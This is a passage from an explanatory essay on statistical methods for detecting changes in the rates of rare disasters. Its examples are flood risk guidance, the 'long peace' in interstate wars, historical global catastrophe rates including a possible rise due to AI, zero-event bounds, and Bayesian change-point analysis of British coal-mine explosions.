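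The results of Luke and colleagues are strong evidence against extrapolating a trend merely because it fits the past. They are less informative about the coming decades, because the records cover a period with less warming than many new structures will experience. A method that ignored warming could have done well in that period and still do badly later. Neighbouring rivers also share wet and dry spells, so the 1,250 records provide far fewer than 1,250 independent tests.

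### What official guidance does now

The US guideline for river floods is Bulletin 17C, which Cohn co-wrote and the US Geological Survey published in 2018. It assumes that flood risk does not change with time, but it tells analysts to include the effect of climate change where there is enough scientific evidence to quantify it. They can do this with time-varying parameters, for instance, and should document and justify their method.

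US engineers currently use rainfall statistics from NOAA's Atlas 14, which assumes stationarity, meaning that the chance of extreme rain stays constant. NOAA says its replacement, Atlas 15, will drop that assumption. The first volume will estimate present risk, allowing for trends in past observations. The second will multiply those estimates by factors from climate models to project risk up to 2100.

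In July 2025, the Spokesman-Review's *NOAA was developing tool to help communities prepare for extreme rainfall* reported that the Commerce Department had suspended work on Volume 2. NOAA later confirmed that both volumes would go ahead, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*. NOAA had planned to release preliminary estimates for the 48 contiguous states at the beginning of 2026, but as of May it expected to release them by September. The public will then review them, and Atlas 14 will remain the national standard until NOAA publishes the final figures.

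English planners make a simpler adjustment for climate change, adding a percentage to the peak flow they estimate from past records. For years this was generally 20%, which would raise the 100-year level in the Gumbel example from 192 to 230. The Environment Agency now publishes separate allowances for each group of river catchments and for three future periods. JBA Trust's *Non-stationarity and flooding* (2018), a report on a workshop, notes that UK flood analysts had not routinely used statistical models that allow for change.

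### Why a mechanism justified the change

Atlas 15's second volume and the English allowances both start from the historical estimate and adjust it using physical climate models, so they don't depend on extrapolating each river's trend. This largely meets Serinaldi and Kilsby's condition for abandoning the assumption of stationarity.

The basic mechanism is well understood. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, a relationship that physicists established without relying on flood records. It gives the direction of the change in heavy rain and a rough idea of its size. Scientists can also measure the driver, global temperature, far more precisely than the frequency of 100-year storms. NOAA plans to index the projections in Volume 2 to levels of warming from 1.5°C to 5°C. Engineers could then use the figures for a lower temperature if the world warms more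 slowly than expected, an adjustment that a model based only on the passage of time doesn't allow.

People who argue that AI has changed the rate of technological catastrophe can cite measurable drivers, such as computing power, but nobody has a comparable law for converting those drivers into a rate, so the size of any change remains unknown.

Even for floods, each step from temperature to damage adds uncertainty. Two degrees of warming would let air hold about 14% more moisture, but Sommer cites a projection that extreme rain in the Midwest would become 20–30% worse. Heavy rain also doesn't always cause a flood. Ivancic and Shaw (2015) examined 390 US catchments and found that rainfall in the top 1% produced river flow in the top 1% only 36% of the time. The figure was 62% when the soil was already wet and 13% when it was dry. The physical case for changing a national rainfall atlas is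 therefore stronger than the case for changing the 100-year flood level of a particular river.

An official estimate of flood risk can rise without the risk having risen. In 2018 NOAA raised its benchmark rainfall figures west of San Antonio by 30–40%, replacing values that many Texas authorities had taken from a 1961 atlas. John Nielsen-Gammon, the state climatologist, told KEDT that he would expect increases from climate change, but that better measurements and models might explain part of the jump in that area. Matthew Berg, a risk consultant, pointed to historical accounts of floods which suggest that the danger there was always greater than the models showed. If so, the atlas figures were already too low in 1961.

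## Interstate wars and whether the long peace is a real change

As with floods, a few extreme wars do most of the damage, but historians have no physical law that predicts how often wars should happen. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the years since the Second World War a "long peace" because the United States and the Soviet Union had not fought each other directly, although many smaller wars took place. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that this peace was part of a lasting decline in violence. Others think it could be luck, with no change in the underlying risk of war.

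The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson studied wars between 1820 and 1945 and concluded that new wars begin as a Poisson process and that their sizes follow a fixed distribution. This model describes what wars might look like if the process behind them did not change. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested it on 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003, using data from the Correlates of War project, which lists wars between recognised states with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

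Clauset called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which is true of about a quarter of the wars.

| Years in which the wars began | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars were therefore half as frequent after 1939 as before.

### A simple check

If large wars arrive at a constant rate, each of the 24 is equally likely to begin in any of the 181 years. The years from 1940 to 2003 make up 35% of the record, so on average they would contain 8.5 large wars. The chance of five or fewer is 9.8%. That is weak evidence of a change, even for someone who had chosen the date in advance.

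Nobody chose the boundary date in advance. People noticed the long peace because a cluster of severe wars had just ended, and a boundary drawn right after such a cluster makes the later years look calm. As with productivity, searching for a date raises the threshold for statistical significance. The test statistic for this comparison is about 2.2, below the 3.84 needed for a date fixed in advance and far below the 8.85 needed for one found by searching.

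The contrast also depends on the years 1914–1939. Between 1823 and 1913 there were nine large wars, or about one every ten years, which is close to the postwar rate. Excluding 1914–1939, the chance of so few large wars after 1939 is about 45%. The long peace may therefore be a return to normal after an unusual period of world wars.

### How heavy tails create apparent trends

Trends in the number of people killed are even harder to judge, because the sizes of wars have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous values are rare but not negligible. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset found that sizes fit a power law:

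probability that a war exceeds x deaths = (x / 7,061)^(−0.53)

Each tenfold increase in size makes a war only about 3.4 times rarer. Human height varies far less, and nobody is twice as tall as the average adult. Clauset imagines Americans whose heights still average 1.7 metres but follow a power law. Most would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking down a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones and might wrongly conclude that Americans were getting shorter.

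The Second World War's 16.6 million battle deaths add about 175,000 to the average for the 95 wars in the record, while the median war killed 7,900. If each new war had a 1 in 95 chance of being as large, there would be a 67% chance that none of the 38 interstate wars the project lists since 1946 would reach that size. Average deaths per war would then fall sharply, even though the chance of such a large war had not changed.

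*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the heavy tail. It measures how much battle deaths rose or fell from one year to the next in wars between 1946 and 2008. A tenfold or even hundredfold increase was about as common as a decrease of the same proportion. A few increases in a row can turn a small war into a huge one. Very large civil wars tended to die down, but the risk of further escalation persisted in wars between states. On this account, the largest wars may not look unusual when they begin, so several decades without one are weak evidence that the danger has gone.

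### Simulating two centuries of war

Clauset also used simulation to find out how often an unchanged process produces a long peace.

1. He kept the actual starting years of the 95 wars.
2. He gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes, which could be drawn more than once.
3. He checked whether the simulated history contained any stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars.
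4. He repeated this many times and counted the histories that did.

About 62% of the histories contained such a stretch. A burst as violent as 1914–1939, with ten or more large wars in 27 years, appeared in about 11%. Clauset concluded that a long peace is entirely typical of an unchanged process.

The 62% is much higher than the 9.8% from the simple check mainly because the quiet stretch could fall anywhere in the record. That allowance is fair, because people would have noticed a long peace whenever it happened. But relatively few wars in the record began in the 19th century, so a simulated history can pass the test because it had few wars in its early decades, even if the usual share of them were large. The real postwar period had plenty of wars, but few were large.

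The evidence for a change looks stronger when only the severity of wars is tested. Of the 57 wars before 1946, 19 were large, compared with 5 of the 38 since. If a war's size were unrelated to its date, the chance of five or fewer large wars in the later group would be about 2%, compared with 9.8% in the test of how often large wars began. The severity test also uses a date chosen after the fact, so its evidence is weaker than the 2% figure suggests.

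### How long the peace would have to last

Clauset then extended the simulated histories beyond 2003, with new wars starting at the historical average of one every 1.91 years. He extended the real record by assuming that large wars would continue at the postwar pace of one every 12.8 years. It took about a century after 2003 for at least 95% of the simulated histories to have more large wars than this extended record. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would take only a few decades less.

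This wait is so long partly because Clauset compared running totals that began in 1823. By 2003 the real total was 24, the average for the unchanged process, because the violence of 1914–1939 had offset the quiet that followed. Comparing the years before and after 1940 would shorten the wait but would require a good reason for choosing 1940.

Clauset acknowledges that 95 wars give his tests limited power, and concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic. He also suggests that peace in Europe may have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving the global rate roughly unchanged. In that case, the process would have changed in every region without a visible break in the world total.

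### Dating a change

In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) reached a different conclusion from the same 95 wars. They modelled the sizes of all the wars, including the small ones, and allowed the distribution to change once. They found evidence of a change, most likely in 1950, the year the Korean War began. The later wars had a lower median size and a less heavy tail.

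The group expressed its uncertainty about the date as a confidence curve, which covers every confidence level at once. The method has three steps.

1. For each possible date, the analyst measures how much worse the model fits with a change at that date than with a change at the best date.
2. The analyst simulates many records with a real change at the date in question and measures the same loss of fit in each.
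3. The height of the curve at that date is the share of simulated records with a smaller loss than the real one.

The curve is lowest at the best estimate. A year where the curve is at 0.6 is in the 90% confidence set but not the 50% one. Unlike an ordinary interval, these sets can have gaps, because two years may both fit better than the years between them. For battle deaths the best estimate is 1950, but 1939 and 1965 are also likely. A change in 1939 would put the Second World War in the new, milder regime, although most people use "the long peace" to mean the period after that war.

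The group has changed its best estimate. According to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, an earlier analysis pointed to 1965, a date that Cunen said was not "bomb-proof".

Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, tried to narrow the date with evidence from books. They reasoned that if attitudes to war had changed, writers might have used different words, so they estimated when the yearly frequency of "anti-war" in Google Books shifted. Their best estimate was 1962, with 1927 and 1971 also plausible. When they combined the two sets of evidence, the estimate was 1965, whether they gave the books full weight or only a fifth.

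The combined curve with full weight looks more precise than the curve for battle deaths alone, but Cunen and Hjort warn that this may be misleading. The calculation assumes that one underlying change affected both the wars and the books, but people in the 1960s may have written "anti-war" more often because they were protesting the Vietnam War. Cunen and Hjort also left out the years before 1914, when writers hardly used the word, because they did not think its first appearance was the change they were looking for. This choice was reasonable, but it partly determined the result.

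### Looking for several changes

In *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) allowed any number of changes, did not specify dates in advance, and included civil and colonial wars. Their method splits the record into segments and adds a break only if it improves the fit by more than a penalty. Because it allows several breaks, it can find a violent period with a beginning and an end, which a method limited to one change cannot.

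Fagan and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with heavy tails. When the data contained no change, one version of the penalty correctly found none in only about 55% of trials, and another found three or more false changes in about 64%. They were therefore most confident in dates that both versions identified.

In the Correlates of War data, the remaining changes were around 1913 and 1946, just before the First World War and just after the Second. A second list of wars, compiled by Kristian Gleditsch, gave less consistent results, with possible changes around 1840, 1936, 1946 and 1994. Only 1994 met the stricter standard, and only when deaths were divided by world population. The clearest result is therefore that the first half of the 20th century was unusually violent. A change in 1946 supports the long peace in the sense that this violence ended, but it doesn't show that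 the later period was safer than the 19th century.

Fagan and colleagues also warn against requiring a historical explanation for every break and against searching for breaks to support a theory. Historians can find a turning point near almost any date. The case for 1950 is somewhat better because, decades before these studies, political scientists had argued that the Korean War taught the superpowers to keep their wars limited. But other scholars could offer explanations for 1945, 1965 or 1989.

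### Why the same wars give different answers

Much of the disagreement is about what should have stayed constant, since wars can change in how often they begin, how large they become, or both. Clauset's simulation focuses on large wars, of which there are only 24. The Oslo model also uses small and medium-sized wars, which gives it more data but requires assuming that one formula describes wars of every size. Slides from a University of Oslo talk report a significant change in the upper quartile of war sizes (p = 0.022) but not in the median. An analyst who looked only at typical wars could therefore miss a change among the larger ones.

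The choice between total deaths and deaths per head of world population matters even more. World population grew roughly sixfold between 1823 and 2003, so wars that each killed the same number of people would show a roughly sixfold decline in deaths per head over that period. Spagat and van Weezel, who considered only 1945 and 1950 as possible break dates, found a fall in war sizes after 1950 only when they divided by population. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found a likely decline from 1947 in deaths per head but no convincing decline in total deaths.

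Clauset objects that dividing war deaths by world population assumes that a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Defenders of the adjustment reply that deaths per head approximate a random person's chance of dying in battle. Both points are right, but they apply to different questions. Deaths per head can mislead about whether states have become less likely to fight large wars, because births in countries at peace lower the figure. They are the natural measure for studying global catastrophes, which are defined by the share of the world's population killed.

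The choice of war list can also reverse the result. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel's *After the Hemoclysm* points out that Correlates of War counts a 19th-century war as interstate only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. The Correlates of War list therefore contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. The paper instead uses Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 that does not require the sides to be states. Wars began half as often in the 19th century as after 1950 in the Correlates of War data, but almost twice as often in Project Mars.

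| Period | Wars per year in Project Mars | Wars with over 100,000 battle deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1899 | About 1.5 | 3 |
| 1900–1950 | 1.04 | 7 |
| 1951–2011 | 0.80 | 4 |

There were 49 wars in the 61 years after 1950, compared with about 82 expected at the average rate for 1800–1950. Spagat and colleagues calculate that the chance of so few at the earlier rate is below 0.0001. For wars larger than the median, they report a p-value of about 0.03. They treat the earlier rate as known exactly. Allowing for uncertainty in that rate raises the p-value for the larger wars to about 0.06, while the p-value for all wars stays below 0.001.

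There is good evidence that the number of wars fell, but the date of the fall is uncertain. Much of it had already happened by the early 20th century, and a test for a break at 1950 would probably be significant even if the real break came in 1900. When Spagat and colleagues compared the years after 1950 with 1900–1950 alone, the p-value was 0.07.

The evidence is weakest for the largest wars, which matter most to the risk of catastrophe. Wars with more than 100,000 battle deaths began about once every 15 years after 1950, compared with once every 33 years in the 19th century, although seven wars are too few to establish a rise. Spagat and colleagues found no good evidence of a decline in the largest quarter of wars when they used total deaths. They calculated that even for wars above the median, their test would have less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% fall in the rate.

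Battle deaths may not measure the same thing throughout the record. Tanisha Fazal has argued that better military medicine now saves soldiers who would once have died, so some of the apparent decline is a shift from deaths to injuries. But battle deaths also leave out disease, which killed more American soldiers than the enemy did in every US war before the Second World War, so counting those deaths would make the earlier wars look worse.

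### Wars since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began a large war by any of these definitions. By mid-2025 the BBC and the Russian news site Mediazona had confirmed the names of more than 100,000 Russian soldiers killed. Those deaths alone are about four times Clauset's threshold.

The war in Ukraine does not overturn the postwar pattern. If it was the only interstate war to begin between 2004 and 2025 that passed 26,625 battle deaths, there have been six large wars in the 86 years since 1940, or one every 14 years, slightly slower than the pace up to 2003. In the simple check, the chance of so few would be 4.6%, compared with 9.8% in 2003. Without the war in Ukraine, it would be 2.4%. The evidence for a change would then be stronger than when Clauset's data ended, but about half as strong as it would have been without the war. The objection to choosing 1940 after the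 fact still applies.

Project Mars includes civil wars in which both sides fight conventionally, so the wars in Sudan and in Ethiopia's Tigray region may also qualify. Spagat and colleagues calculated in 2023 that four new wars between 2012 and 2031 that ranked in the largest quarter would be enough to prevent a significant fall in the rate of such wars. They thought new wars were unlikely to reverse their other results.

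Counts like these give every large war the same weight. A third world war beginning in 2026 would raise the figure in the simple check from 4.6% to about 7.5%, the same as a war that barely passed 26,625 deaths. An analyst could therefore correctly conclude that large wars had become rarer and still know little about the worst ones. To estimate the risk of those, Clauset uses the shape of the upper tail of the distribution of war sizes. Assuming the process that produces wars has not changed, he estimates a 43% chance that the next hundred years will include a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

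## Global catastrophes since 1500 and how long a higher rate could go unseen

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (Steinhardt, 2023) estimates how often global catastrophes happen from any cause, including war. Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. He found 11 events since 1500 that lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1% of humanity, which works out to about a 2% chance of such an event each year. His draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, gives the details.

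| Event | Years | Share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox in Mexico | 1519–20 | 1.3% |
| Cocoliztli epidemic in Mexico | 1545–48 | 1.7% |
| Deccan famine, India | 1630–32 | 1.4% |
| Great Bengal famine | 1769–73 | 1.2% |
| Chalisa famine, India | 1783–84 | 1.2% |
| Doji bara famine, India | 1789–93 | 1.2% |
| Famines in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere | 1876–79 | 1.2% |
| Famines in east-central China | 1907–11 | 1.3% |
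| First World War | 1914–18 | 1.1% |
| Spanish flu | 1918–20 | 2.2% |
| Second World War | 1939–45 | 3.1% |

Steinhardt also looked at technological disasters, but their death tolls were much smaller. He concluded that no new technology had caused a catastrophe of this size. This conclusion depends on counting deaths from tanks and bombers as deaths from war.

The count depends on the threshold, the death estimates and how long an event can last. Raising the threshold from 1% to 1.5% would leave only three of the 11 events. An older table in the draft lists 18 million deaths for the First World War instead of 20 million, which would put it just below 1%. The same table lists 29 million for the Great Chinese Famine of 1959–61, also just below 1%, though some historians' estimates are high enough to include it. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed about 2.2% of humanity, but Steinhardt left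 it out because it lasted 14 years. If its deaths were spread evenly, about 1.6% of humanity would have died in ten of those years.

Steinhardt extrapolated the rate of worse catastrophes. Among events that killed more than 1% of humanity, he found that an event ten times as deadly was roughly a tenth as common, which implies a rate of 0.2% a year for events that kill at least 10%. No event since 1500 came close to that size. Two have occurred since the year 1, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death, which is about half the extrapolated rate.

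### What the record leaves out

Steinhardt's full list contains five events that killed at least 1% of humanity between the years 1 and 1500, and 11 since. Taken at face value, the rate rose about sixfold around 1500. He thinks it very likely that the list has a reporting bias, with recent disasters recorded more completely than old ones. The apparent increases in the 1500s and 1900s affect every category, including famines, which better technology should have made rarer. An epidemic in the Americas in the year 900 could have killed 1% of humanity without leaving any written trace.

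Geologists have a similar problem with very large volcanic eruptions. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites two estimates of how often an eruption ejects at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. One is every 1.1 million years and the other is every 17,000 years, a 65-fold difference. The shorter interval comes from a 2018 study by Jonathan Rougier and colleagues, who made more allowance for eruptions missing from the record.

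Steinhardt tested whether the rate was constant between 1500 and 1900 by counting the events in each decade that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. A Ljung–Box test, which checks whether the count in one decade helps predict later counts, gave a p-value of 0.36. A Wald–Wolfowitz test, which checks whether busy and quiet decades come in unusually long or short runs, gave 0.26. Neither result is evidence of a change, but such tests can easily miss one. *Power of earthquake cluster detection tests* (2012) simulated 110-year records of earthquakes that came in clusters. When each cluster contained few earthquakes, the records looked more like those a constant rate would produce, and the tests detected the clustering less often.

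The most visible change is the drop in catastrophes since about 1950. Among events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, Steinhardt counted nine famines, five wars and two epidemics in the first half of the 20th century, and one of each in the second half. If those 19 events were independent and equally likely to fall in either half, the chance of three or fewer in the second would be about 0.2%. But the events were not independent, because wars cause famines and spread disease. As with the long peace, people also chose the dividing date after seeing the data.

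The 1% list is much weaker evidence of a calm. None of its 11 events came after 1945, but if they had occurred at random times between 1500 and 2026, there would be a 16% chance that none fell in the last 81 years. Steinhardt credits better food production and storage for the decline in famines and hopes this decline will last. He is less confident about the decline in wars, which he attributes to American dominance.

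### Years or economic growth

Using a rate per year assumes that calendar time measures how many chances a catastrophe has had to happen. Steinhardt asks whether population, economic growth or technological progress would be a better measure. World GDP, for example, has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the years 1 and 1900. If the risk were the same for each doubling, half of all catastrophes since the year 1 should have happened after 1900.

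The 1% list has 16 events since the year 1, four of them after 1900. A constant rate per doubling of GDP predicts eight after 1900, while a constant rate per year predicts about one. Neither fits well, but if the list is missing many early catastrophes, the true share after 1900 is lower than four in 16, which favours a constant rate per year. Steinhardt also thought that the data did not support a constant rate per doubling of GDP, but wanted a more detailed analysis.

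The choice of unit matters because some people expect AI to speed up growth. At 3% annual growth, GDP doubles about every 23 years, and at 15% it doubles about every five. If the risk per doubling stayed the same, the risk per year would rise nearly fivefold. An analyst would see a structural break when counting in years but not when counting in doublings.

### Detecting a rise from 2% a year

Suppose the old rate is exactly 2% a year and an analyst tests whether it has risen in the last four years, roughly the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT. The test uses the Poisson model and the usual 5% significance level.

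1. At the old rate, the expected number of catastrophes in four years is 0.02 × 4 = 0.08.
2. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.08) = 7.7%. That is above 5%, so one catastrophe is not enough to reject "no change".
3. The chance of at least two is 1 − e^(−0.08) × (1 + 0.08) = 0.3%, so two are enough.
4. If the rate has risen tenfold, the expected number is 0.8, and the chance of at least two is 1 − e^(−0.8) × (1 + 0.8) = 19%.

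The analyst would therefore miss a tenfold rise about four times out of five. There has been no such catastrophe in these four years, which is 92% likely at the old rate and 45% likely after a tenfold rise. This lowers the odds of a tenfold rise, relative to the old rate, by only a factor of about two. It is almost no evidence against a doubling, since four years without a catastrophe would still be 85% likely.

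If the rate rose tenfold, the analyst would have to wait about 15 years for 80% power. Over that time, there would be an average of 0.3 catastrophes and a 3.7% chance of two or more at the old rate, compared with an average of three and an 80% chance of two or more at the new rate.

| Rise in the rate | Chance of detection after four years | Years until detection is 80% likely | Catastrophes needed by then |
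|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1% | About 450 | 15 |
| Threefold | 2% | About 150 | 7 |
| Fivefold | 6% | About 55 | 4 |
| Tenfold | 19% | About 15 | 2 |

Detecting a higher rate takes proportionally longer for rarer events. Steinhardt forecast that AI would add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity in the next 25 years. That would roughly triple the annual rate from 0.2%. Confirming such a rise by counting these catastrophes would take about 1,500 years.

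All these figures are calculated as if the old rate were known. *Rare Event Statistics Applied to Fast Radio Bursts* (2016) describes the same shortcut in astronomy, where researchers who detected four radio pulses in 552 hours would commonly take that as the true rate. The paper uses a probability distribution for the rate instead. Eleven catastrophes in 523 years give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 3.8% a year for the old rate, even if the list is complete.

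An analyst can allow for this by comparing the two periods directly, as in the simple check on large wars. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) calls this the conditional test and proposes an alternative that is more likely to detect a real difference. Under the conditional test, two catastrophes in 15 years would still be significant, but the p-value would rise from 0.037 to 0.049.

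Even with an endless future record, the conditional test would detect a doubling of the rate only about 85% of the time. The analyst would know the new rate exactly but would still have to estimate the old one from only about 11 events.

### When the count is zero

Someone who is interested only in catastrophes caused by technology has no events to count. If the record begins with the steam engines of the 1770s, it covers about 250 years. The rate that would make such a long quiet period only 5% likely satisfies

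e^(−rate × 250) = 0.05

so the rate is 3.0/250, or 1.2% a year. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who claimed that an operation had no complications because they had not seen any yet.

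It would be a mistake to use the 1.2% upper bound as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make a side effect unseen in a drug's trials appear more common than it is. For a single best estimate, Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n), which here gives 0.16% a year.

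When no events have occurred, there is no neutral way to estimate their rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compared several prior distributions that statisticians use to represent ignorance. The choice of prior largely determines the estimate when there are no events, though it makes little difference when there are many. For 250 years without an event, three of these priors give average rates of about 0.4%, 0.2% and zero per year.

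Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious bound can lead people to underestimate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three's cautious bound on the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their best estimate of that rate, which also drew on medical experts' knowledge of the test, gave 5.3%.

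An analyst who cautiously assumes a high past rate will also find it harder to show that technological risk has risen. Suppose a first catastrophe comes within four years. If the old rate was 1.2% a year, the chance of one that soon was 4.7%, which is barely significant. If it was 0.16%, the chance was only 0.6%.

The conditional test does not require choosing a value for the old rate. If exactly one catastrophe occurs in 254 years and the rate is constant, the chance that it falls in the last four is 4/254, or about 1.6%. A single technological catastrophe in the next four years would therefore be enough to reject a constant rate at the 5% level. Until one happens, the count is zero and the test cannot find evidence of a rise, however large the rise has been. If the first catastrophe came 14 years from now, the p-value would be 14/264, or 0.053, which is just too high to reject a constant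 rate.

When a medical study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how carefully the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed for how long. The first question is easy to answer here, because nobody would have overlooked a technological disaster that killed 1% of humanity. The second is harder, because most of the 250 years provide no evidence about recent technologies. For nuclear weapons, the 81 years since 1945 give an upper bound of 3.7% a year. For widely used AI chatbots, four years give an upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes a year, and almost every serious estimate is already below that. A forecaster who gives a much lower estimate has to assume that AI resembles earlier technologies.

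### What 200,000 years of survival can establish

A much longer record without any events can provide a useful bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years to estimate an upper bound on the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. If the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be 10%. At 1 in 14,000, it would be one in a million. Using the same reasoning as the rule of three, with different cut-offs, they concluded that the annual risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

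One objection is that only survivors can examine their own history. If developing science takes a long time, every species that examines its history will find a long record of survival, even if most species like it died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues simulated this effect in several ways. When science depended on a single chance development, the bounds changed by less than a factor of two, however slow that development usually was. This is because, with a high extinction risk, the few species that succeeded would mostly have done so early and would see a short record.

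The bias was severe only if science needed a very long and nearly fixed time to develop. The researchers thought this implausible, partly because some people in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The bounds also fit the fossil record of other mammals, whose extinction rates are lower still.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their bounds only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, which excludes nuclear weapons and other dangers people have created. Humanity's survival limits only the average risk over 200,000 years, which a recent rise hardly affects. If the annual risk of extinction had jumped to 1 in 1,000 in 1946, 87 times the lower of their two bounds, humanity would still have had a 92% chance of surviving until now.

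The old record can still show how large an increase in risk a claim implies. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a natural disease that modern travel has made more dangerous. Anyone who now puts its chance of causing extinction above 1 in 1,000 per year must also think that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk at least 14-fold. They can then ask whether travel could plausibly have had so large an effect.

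## Coal-mine explosions and the prior probability of a break

Even a large rise in the rate of global catastrophes could take decades to show up in a count of them. Until then, a forecaster's estimate depends heavily on how likely a rise seemed before the count began. In Bayesian statistics, the forecaster states that initial judgement as a number, the prior break probability, and calculates how far the data should change it. Statisticians often teach the method with a record of British coal-mine explosions, in which the data are strong enough to outweigh almost any prior.

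The record lists 191 disasters between March 1851 and March 1962 that each killed at least ten people. There were 127 in the 41 years up to 1891, or 3.1 a year, and 64 in the next 71 years, or 0.9 a year. Adrian Raftery and V. E. Akman analysed the data in 1986 and concluded, according to *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference for Poisson point processes* (2018), that most of the decline came from an abrupt fall sometime between 1887 and 1895.

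### Two rates and an unknown date

The simplest model has three unknowns: the rate before the break, the rate after it and the last year of the old rate. Disasters follow a Poisson process in each period. The analyst gives each unknown a prior distribution, which describes what values seem plausible before anyone looks at the data. Combining these priors with the data gives the posterior distribution, which describes what values seem plausible afterwards.

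For the date, a common prior makes every year equally likely. For the rates, analysts usually choose a Gamma distribution, which has two settings, a and b, and an average of a/b. It works as if the analyst had already seen a disasters in b years. After s real disasters in n years, the average estimate of the rate is

(a + s) / (b + n)

In *Bayesian Loss-based Approach to Change Point Analysis*, Hinoveanu, Leisen and Villa (2017) set a to 2 and b to 1 for both rates, which is equivalent to two disasters in one year. If the old rate ended with 1891, the estimates are 129/42, or 3.07 disasters a year, for the old rate and 66/72, or 0.92 a year, for the new one. A much more pessimistic prior, equivalent to ten disasters in one year, would raise them only to 3.26 and 1.03.

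Lopes (2014), in *Gibbs sampler*, gives an exact formula for the date. Suppose the old rate lasted m years, which contained s of the 191 disasters. With a = 2 and b = 1, that date has a weight of

(s + 1)! × (192 − s)! / [(m + 1)^(s + 2) × (113 − m)^(193 − s)]

The analyst calculates this weight for every possible m and divides each weight by the total. The result is about 24% for 1891, 18% for 1890 and 15% for 1889.

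Bradley Carlin, Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith published the best-known analysis of this kind in 1992. López-Gómez, Gómez-Rubio and García-Donato repeated it with a newer method in *Efficient model exploration with the integrated nested Laplace approximation* (2026) and found very similar rates. They estimated 3.12 disasters a year before the break (with a 95% probability of lying between 2.59 and 3.73) and 0.92 after it (0.71 to 1.17). The most probable date was again 1891, with a probability of 23%. Lopes gives a 95% interval of 1886 to 1896 for the date.

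### What the coal data settle

The Bayes factor measures how much more probable the data are under one model than under another. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives the posterior odds. Hinoveanu and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of 6.2 trillion for one break against none. Someone who had given a break only a one-in-a-million chance would therefore now put the odds at about six million to one in favor of it.

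The exact year is much less certain, so a prior on the date still matters. The Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1887 limited child labour, set out inspection procedures and regulated how mines were built. If an analyst expected the Act to work and gave 1887 ten times the prior weight of any other year, the posterior probability that 1887 was the last year of the old rate would be 53%, compared with 10% if all years had equal prior weight.

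The data don't identify the cause either. Raftery and Akman suggested two other possible causes, a decline in labour productivity at the end of the 1880s and the founding of the Miners' Federation, a trade union, in 1889. All three explanations fit the same few years.

The huge Bayes factor compares an abrupt change only with no change, so it does not show that the fall was sudden either. *Scalable Gaussian Processes for Characterizing Multidimensional Change Surfaces* (2015) describes a model that allows a gradual transition. The model was not given the date of the Act. It placed the change in the right period but estimated that most of it took about 11 years.

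*Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference for Poisson point processes* also points out that the usual analyses do not adjust for the size of the industry, and that a more precise one would. British coal output more than quadrupled between the mid-1850s and 1913, so the risk per tonne probably fell by a larger proportion than the number of disasters did.

### When the number of breaks is unknown

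Most published analyses find a second break in the coal data around 1945, according to *Product Partition Dynamic Generalized Linear Models* (2021). *Hidden Markov Model Applications in Change-Point Analysis* (2012) puts the two breaks at 1886 and 1947. Only four disasters occurred in the 15 years after 1947, but the evidence for a second break is far weaker than for the first. With Hinoveanu and colleagues' prior on the rates, and every pair of break dates equally likely in advance, the Bayes factor for two breaks against one is only about 2.

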